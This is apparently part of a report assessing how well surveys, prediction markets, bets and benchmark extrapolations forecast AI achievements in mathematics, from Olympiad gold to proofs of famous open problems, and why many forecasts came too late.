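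Whether AI can already do the journal-theorem task depends on the words "routinely" and "autonomously" and on the requirement that it come up with the theorems. Tim Gowers judged OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture good enough for a top journal, but Erdős had posed the question, and AI systems still fail on the great majority of Erdős problems that researchers give them. The task is therefore probably not yet feasible if the question is read strictly. The 2024 preprint's summary of the question omits all three requirements, and a reader who saw only the summary could reasonably say that AI had done the task by the summer of 2026.

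Whether a proof counts for the long-standing problem depends on the clause "without more input from humans". Alpöge chose the research direction for the Riemann Hypothesis, so that proof doesn't qualify. The Navier–Stokes proof would qualify if OpenAI's staff left the agents to work alone after posing the problem, and if a blow-up caused by an external force answers the original question. The unit-distance result may be an even better match, because it came from a test on a collection of Erdős problems. The only condition is that such a collection is the kind of list AI Impacts had in mind.

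The 2024 survey moved the date for "every task" five years earlier. The same shift would still put the date for journal theorems at about 2040.

In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its sampling in detail, but sees little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### An expert panel and a survey about FrontierMath

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy every month. In the panel's second survey, the institute asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)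 reports, 60% by 2040. At least a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, while another quarter put it at 10% or less.

Human involvement matters much less here than in AI Impacts' question, because "substantially assist" clearly covers Claude's work on the Riemann Hypothesis. It is less clear when a problem counts as solved. If a machine-checked proof that mathematicians accept is enough, the Riemann Hypothesis was solved in November 2026, so the 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81 and the 20% forecast for 2030 scores 0.64. If the Clay Institute has to recognize the solution first, the problem can't count as solved before late 2028, and the 10% forecast would score 0.01, which is almost perfect.

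Wording can also mislead readers of a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented an answer about the share of panelists who would choose a scenario as if it were the scenario's probability. The institute corrected this after readers objected. The two figures can be very different. For example, a forecaster who is sure that 30% of a panel will vote for an option would give it almost no chance of winning a majority.

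AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to make a much shorter-range forecast: the best score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems at the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 passed the median forecast a year early, scoring 24% at the end of 2024. People who answered after that result predicted much higher scores.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, by the end of 2025, the combined forecasts in this survey were about right on benchmarks. AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior, with very short timelines to human-level AI. They may have done well because they followed the field closely, because some answered after o3, or because a year is a short time. The result doesn't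 show that they would have been better than AI Impacts' respondents at predicting a solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and can revise them at any time. A July 2025 copy of its question *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) also shows forecasts for two other questions. Forecasters expected a publicly available language model to reach Olympiad gold by January 10, 2026, and an open-source AI to do so by June 21, 2026.

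OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores that same month, but with models the public couldn't use. DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone can download, matched them in November 2025. Both forecasts were too late, by about six weeks and seven months respectively, if marks from DeepSeek's own experts count. If only official marks count, DeepSeek's result doesn't resolve either question. These errors are much smaller than those in the AI Impacts surveys, but forecasting an event a few months ahead is much easier than forecasting it decades ahead.

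Metaculus has had at least three questions about the Millennium problems:

| Question | When | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone solve another problem before 2028? | January 2025 | 182 | 58% |
| Will AI solve the next one? | December 2024 | 225 | 40% |
| When will an AI "operating independently" solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal? | January 2025 | 14 | December 2033 |
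| | August 2025 | 18 | August 2035 |
| | June 2026 | 17 | December 2035 |

The outcome of Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* is likely to depend on its deadline. Mathematicians already accept that the Riemann Hypothesis is proved, but the Clay Institute can't award a prize for it before 2028. The 58% forecast scores 0.18 if the question requires only mathematicians' acceptance and 0.34 if it requires a prize.

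The answer to Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* depends on which problem was solved next. If Navier–Stokes counts, the answer is probably yes, because OpenAI's agents did the search. If it doesn't count because of the external force, the next problem solved was the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved together. The answer would then depend on whether "by AI" includes a joint effort.

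Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the strictest conditions. The Riemann proof does not meet the independence requirement, and it also had no publishable paper when it was released. The Navier–Stokes proof more plausibly meets that requirement, but its paper still has to pass peer review. If a journal accepts the paper in 2027, the last forecast in the table will be about eight years too late.

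The median forecast for this question was also two years later in June 2026 than in January 2025, even though AI had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and disproved the unit-distance conjecture in between. The question had fewer than 20 forecasters, so one or two new participants could have caused the shift.

Two prediction markets, where people trade shares in possible outcomes, show how much the list of answers can matter. In July 2025 *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave AI a 31% chance of solving one in 2025–2029. The same author's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% for the same period. The first market divided 2030–2049 into five-year periods, while the second offered it as a single answer. People tend to spread their probability over the options they see, so having several later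 options may have drawn it away from 2025–2029. Each market had only about 50 traders, so chance may also explain part of the gap.

### Why so many dates were too late

How people answered can explain only part of the error. Asking for probabilities at fixed dates pushes forecasts later, and so does averaging in people who expect an event to take centuries. But in 2023, even the respondents who named years put "every task" half as far away as the other respondents did. Halving the 27-year forecast for a Millennium-type problem would still give about 2037.

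Status-quo bias, the tendency to expect things to continue much as before, better explains the LEAP panel's forecasts. In the 25 years after the Clay Institute announced its list of seven problems, mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. If solutions keep arriving at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one is 8% within 2 years, 18% within 5 and 45% within 15. The panel's forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%, the first two of which are close to these figures. We don't know that the experts reasoned this way, but their short-term forecasts imply that AI will barely speed up progress.

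AI Impacts' respondents also seem to have reacted slowly. Their forecast date for "every task" moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the survey that followed the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had widened the sample by then, but researchers from the original conferences gave much the same answers as the newcomers.

Vague wording explains some of the disputes about outcomes, but not the inaccurate Putnam forecast, where the task was clear. Vague wording probably affects the theorem question most, because someone who imagined an AI choosing its own research program should have given a later date than someone who imagined it proving one good theorem.

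The shift from specialized provers to general models may be the most important explanation. In 2016 it was reasonable to expect that mathematics would need a separate system, and to doubt that many people would try to build one. Instead, companies spent enormous sums on general models, which learned to reason about mathematics along with other subjects. Under the definition of "feasible", respondents were supposed to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to try, but they may still have found it hard to imagine the result of an effort that nobody was making.

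The order of events fits this explanation. In 2023, respondents expected AI to prove journal theorems at least 12 years after it achieved a top Putnam score. The unit-distance disproof came only about five months after AxiomProver's perfect Putnam score, and a general-purpose model produced it. The forecasters seem to have assumed that contests and research would each need a separate breakthrough. If the same improvements in general models helped with both, then much of the forecasters' error about mathematics came from a single mistake about general models.

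## Forecasts by bets and by extrapolating trends

Survey respondents rarely give their reasons, so when a survey's predicted date is wrong, we can seldom tell which belief was mistaken. Some forecasters have staked money or their reputation on a prediction and explained their thinking. Others have extrapolated a date from past test scores, which at least shows how they reached the forecast.

### Olympiad gold by 2025

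In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both known for their work on the dangers of advanced AI, debated how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, because many people work on any valuable problem and most improvements are small. Yudkowsky thought that a few discoveries could bring sudden large gains. In a transcript of part of the debate, by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned how much we can infer from the small size of most innovations. He said that whether a different kind of algorithm could match human scientists with modest computing power is just a fact about the physical world.

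Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to bet on something that would be settled soon, but they found few clear disagreements. One was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance below 8% for the 2022 to 2025 contests, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Forecasters on Metaculus also gave about 8% at the time, with a median date of 2039.

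OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Settling the bet still took some interpretation, because Christiano had used the rules of a public challenge that required developers to release their AI before the contest, while Yudkowsky had predicted only that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on the bet, records Christiano's attempts to clarify the deadline. Christiano eventually agreed that the answer was yes.

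Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold medal at 16%, and Christiano had put it at 8%. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, if the forecasts fully represented their views. Without a gold medal, the odds would have been about 1.1 to 1 (92/84) in Christiano's favor. Christiano at first suggested that readers weigh the two men this way, but withdrew the suggestion because neither had thought carefully about the Olympiad. Both had considered gold unlikely, so both have poor Brier scores (0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano).

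Christiano explained in advance why the bet would reveal little about their larger disagreement. Few people had worked on theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and his view that progress is smooth applies to crowded fields. But he said a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. If he gave gold an 8% chance, then to be consistent he should have lowered this estimate only to about 24% without a gold medal.

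He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and this forecast seems to have held up. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither gold-medal system solved it. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this question, so it doesn't help us compare the two.

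How AI systems reached gold also surprised people. A commenter on Christiano's post who had served on the jury of a harder contest expected dedicated solvers to earn many of the points, for example by turning geometry problems into algebra. The 2025 systems were instead general models that wrote their solutions in prose, so the seemingly sudden jump in Olympiad results may have been part of much steadier progress in general models.

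### Szegedy's superhuman mathematician

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, argued in a 2020 paper that autoformalization would lead to very strong mathematical reasoning. A prover would try to prove the translated statements, and the translator and prover would each provide training material for the other. Because a proof assistant checks the proofs, the system could keep improving without people labeling its work. His target date for a superhuman AI mathematician was about 2029. In 2024 he changed it to 2026 because progress had been faster than he expected.

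*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* later made the related argument that to exceed people at mathematics, a system has to learn from solutions people couldn't have produced, so a fixed collection of human work isn't enough. Automatic checking makes such learning easier in mathematics than in most other jobs. The author thought progress might slow temporarily while developers moved beyond human data, but wouldn't have bet on it.

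In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere for their map, which would make the map reversible if the conjecture were true, but the map sends three different points to the same place. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that the result showed that language models have the potential to eventually become the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had predicted. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one could check that the answer was correct, but that he missed having an explanation of why.

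Szegedy's date now looks much better than most. If "superhuman" means proving theorems that no person has managed to prove, 2026 was about right. He was only partly right about how it would happen. AlphaProof trained on millions of translated problems, much as he had proposed. But the strongest systems of 2026 are general models, and their developers haven't disclosed how much of the training used formal proofs.

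### The Litt–Besiroglu wager

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who later commented on the Riemann proof, bet that AI would not be writing top-quality research papers by 2030. His opponent was Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. The two describe the terms slightly differently:

| Term | Besiroglu's description | Litt's description |
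|---|---|---|
| Quality | Number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 | Comparable to the best few papers published in 2025 |
| Human help | No detailed mathematical guidance | Autonomous |
| Cost | At most $100,000 of computing per paper | Comparable to the cost of human experts |
| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 |

Besiroglu's terms come from *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), a prediction market he opened on the bet, and Litt's come from an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). *Annals* is one of the most selective journals in the field, but Litt's standard, the best few papers of a year, is higher than that of a typical *Annals* paper. The difference could matter, although Litt is also the judge.

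Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, which made sense only if Litt thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. In February 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose and that he had misjudged what existing models could do, "let alone near-future models". Traders on Besiroglu's market gave AI a 63% chance in April.

The wager is still open, but later results support Litt's concession. *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (MINT Research, 2026) relays a report that Tim Gowers would have recommended the unit-distance disproof to *Annals*, though that result is in geometry, not number theory. OpenAI's October release included a major advance in number theory, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip of fixed width. Earlier results covered only an ever-narrowing region. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person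 who had done this would receive an instant Fields Medal.

Zvi also reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem and used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution found. That suggests that neither autonomy nor cost will be much of an obstacle. But the zeta function result was one of the few that took more than one prompt, so it is less clear how autonomous that work was. Litt also has to judge papers, not just theorems, and many of OpenAI's manuscripts were hard to read. More than three years remain, and these problems look much easier to fix than the ones the models have already overcome.

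### What skeptical mathematicians predicted

Litt explained his earlier caution in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in July 2025. He contrasted contest problems with research that takes months or years, and listed likely obstacles, such as long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He allowed that some or all of these might soon be solved. By the following spring, he was telling Nature that skeptics were wrong about AI's future potential. He was also puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge weren't already making big discoveries. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he said he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years, with AI as a tool.

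Terence Tao's forecast for the Riemann Hypothesis failed much faster. In October 2026, 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, he suggested that a proof might come around 2050 and would need something beyond current AI. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he had said that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution requires new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

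Reports disagree about how firm that date was. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao said nobody should expect a solution before 2050. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he thought that people and AI might find one by 2050. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying "maybe 2050", which suggests a guess more than a considered estimate.

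Either way, he greatly underestimated current AI. He may still have been right about the mathematics, since Alpöge describes the proof as combining two quite different ideas, one of them new. Tao acknowledged the progress, but The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. He compared the approach to strip-mining.

Litt lost a second bet over the Riemann Hypothesis. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet him at even odds that someone would prove it by the end of 2026, and won $200. The bet could still have been a good one for Litt, since his expected profit was $180 if the chance of a proof was 5% and each man staked $200. The loss is evidence that the chance was higher than most people thought, but one bet isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

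We should be equally careful with forecasts that came true. Zvi credits a July 2026 post by someone called Myk, but it is better read as a story that got one date right by luck. The post named November 21 as the date the hypothesis would be settled, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that day. The same post also has someone calling the halting problem a confusion in February 2027 and one of Gödel's results being overturned two days later.

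Some forecasters overestimate AI. *2025 in AI predictions* graded named people's predictions about 2025 and found that most had expected too much, although people who make bold short-term predictions are more likely to be enthusiasts. Predictions for 2026 often underestimated AI instead. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer its author considered that prediction refuted, but when she looked more closely, she found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed.

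### Drawing a curve through test scores

Extrapolating a trend also requires judgment, although it looks more objective than a personal forecast. Forecasters plot past scores on a benchmark against time, fit a curve, choose a score that represents human performance, and see when the curve reaches it. Each step involves a choice, and these choices can move the date by years.

The best-known example is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems scored by their final answers. In 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the set, commissioned forecasts of the best score each June from 2022 to 2025. They surprised him by how much progress they predicted, but they were far too low:

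| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% by January |

(The first forecast is as given in *AI's bewildering rate of change*. The result for 2023 comes from Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, and the last from Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question on the same site.)

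Models reached the score forecast for 2025 about three years early. The jump in 2022 came from Google's Minerva, which had trained on a lot of mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer among many attempts. The best model of 2021 had also trained on a large collection of mathematics, but it gave only one answer to each problem. Forecasters can't predict how much a new method will add by extrapolating from past scores.

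Forecasters then overcorrected. For June 2023, the median Metaculus forecast was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below that range. Forecasters may now be overcorrecting again on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Zvi reports that the chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on real-money markets in the week of the Riemann announcement. He thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

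### The ceiling at 100% and the changing test

A straight line through the scores on MATH for 2021 and 2022 rises by 43.4 points a year and passes 100% in the summer of 2023. Forecasters often instead use an S-shaped curve, which levels off as it nears 100%. The simplest version assumes that the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rise by the same amount each year, where *p* is the share of problems solved. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% is about as big a step as going from 88% to 95%.

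Here is what both methods would have predicted from two consecutive June scores:

| Scores used | Date predicted | Straight line | S-curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | June 2023 | 94% | 93% | 69.6% |
| 2022 and 2023 | January 2025 | 99% | 89% | 94.8% |

The S-curve avoids impossible scores, but it doesn't give a stable date. Suppose the threshold is 90%, about what an Olympiad gold medalist scored on MATH. A curve fitted to the first two scores reaches 90% in May 2023, and one fitted to the next two reaches it in March 2025. Fitting more points would make the date somewhat more stable, but new benchmarks have few points, and old ones are often close to their ceiling.

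The ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Suppose that 10 of 100 problems have wrong answers in the answer key, and a model solves 72 of the others. Its score is 72%. If the developers then remove the faulty problems, its score rises to 80%, although the model hasn't changed. On the S-curve, MATH scores took more than six months to rise by the same 8 points between 2022 and 2023.

Researchers can change the test in less obvious ways. In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported 78.2% on MATH. They had moved 4,500 of its 5,000 test problems into their training data and tested on the other 500. Metaculus evidently didn't count this score. If it had, its forecast of 76.3% would have been slightly too low instead of too high.

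On FrontierMath, extrapolating a short trend predicted scores much less accurately than Metaculus forecasters did. Models solved under 2% of the problems when Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI announced about 25% for o3 the next month. A straight line through these two scores reaches 100% by the following spring. In March 2025, the Metaculus forecasters expected a best score of 43.4% at the end of the year, and OpenAI reported about 40% for GPT-5.2 in December.

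That was a good forecast, but it looked only nine months ahead and was made after most of the surprising results had appeared. Traders also disagreed about which scores should count. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, some wanted to accept companies' own figures, such as the 32% OpenAI had reported. Others distrusted those figures or objected that more computing during the test can raise a model's score without any change to the model.

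Even a perfect extrapolation of MATH scores wouldn't have predicted when models would match human experts. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024, above the gold medalist's 90%. Ten months later, when experts marked the best public model's proofs at the Olympiad, its score was still too low for a bronze medal. A high score on MATH shows that models can solve most of its school-level problems, but not that they can write a proof, let alone do research.

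Measuring difficulty by how long people take has a similar weakness. Litt told Epoch AI that top students have about an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem, but that many professional mathematicians would need longer. So a model that solves "90-minute" contest problems may not be able to do 90 minutes of a mathematician's ordinary work.

### Forecasts still open in late 2026

An's *Forward looking* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will both write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician, not counting proofs in Lean and similar systems. The prediction about writing is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October and few mathematicians could do that outside their own specialty. Testing the prediction about checking requires models and mathematicians to judge the same proofs, including subtly wrong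 ones. Even a model that checked proofs better than the median mathematician might not be reliable enough to use without Lean, because human referees also miss errors.

A bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027. One of its ten tasks is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify. According to Marcus, talks between Litt and Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, made the task easier. The test would use 20 papers from different areas, and their proofs would have to rest on results already in formal libraries or reachable with limited extra reading. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this is feasible, but the judges would still have to decide whether a Lean proof must follow the original argument or may use a different one.

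Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* has a much higher standard. The test is whether a person with the AI's abilities would count as the greatest mathematician, or at least the greatest raw talent, of all time. The criteria describe a system that settles a famous open problem but still often fails on problems that people can solve, which fits the AI systems of late 2026 fairly well. They explicitly exclude the ability to know which questions to ask.

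There are few dated forecasts specifically about AI choosing mathematical problems. The closest is AI Impacts' 2045 forecast for journal theorems, which AI has to come up with itself. A fair test would need a record of who proposed each question, including the ones that led nowhere. Without that record, a company could pick the best of thousands of generated questions and present it as evidence of the model's taste.

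Mathematicians have offered more opinions than testable forecasts about AI's role in building theories. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a panel at which Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that people would still supply new theories, ideas and frameworks, with AI helping them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal the same year, doubted that the profession would survive in its present form. Neither prediction has a deadline. Peter Sarnak's proposed test with the Ramanujan conjecture has clear terms but no date or probability.

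In his essay, Litt asks whether a model could invent something like the scheme, a concept that reshaped algebraic geometry in the twentieth century. Forecasters could predict how many mathematicians outside an AI's developer will adopt a definition that the AI introduced unprompted. The forecast would need a late deadline, because even good definitions can take years to catch on.
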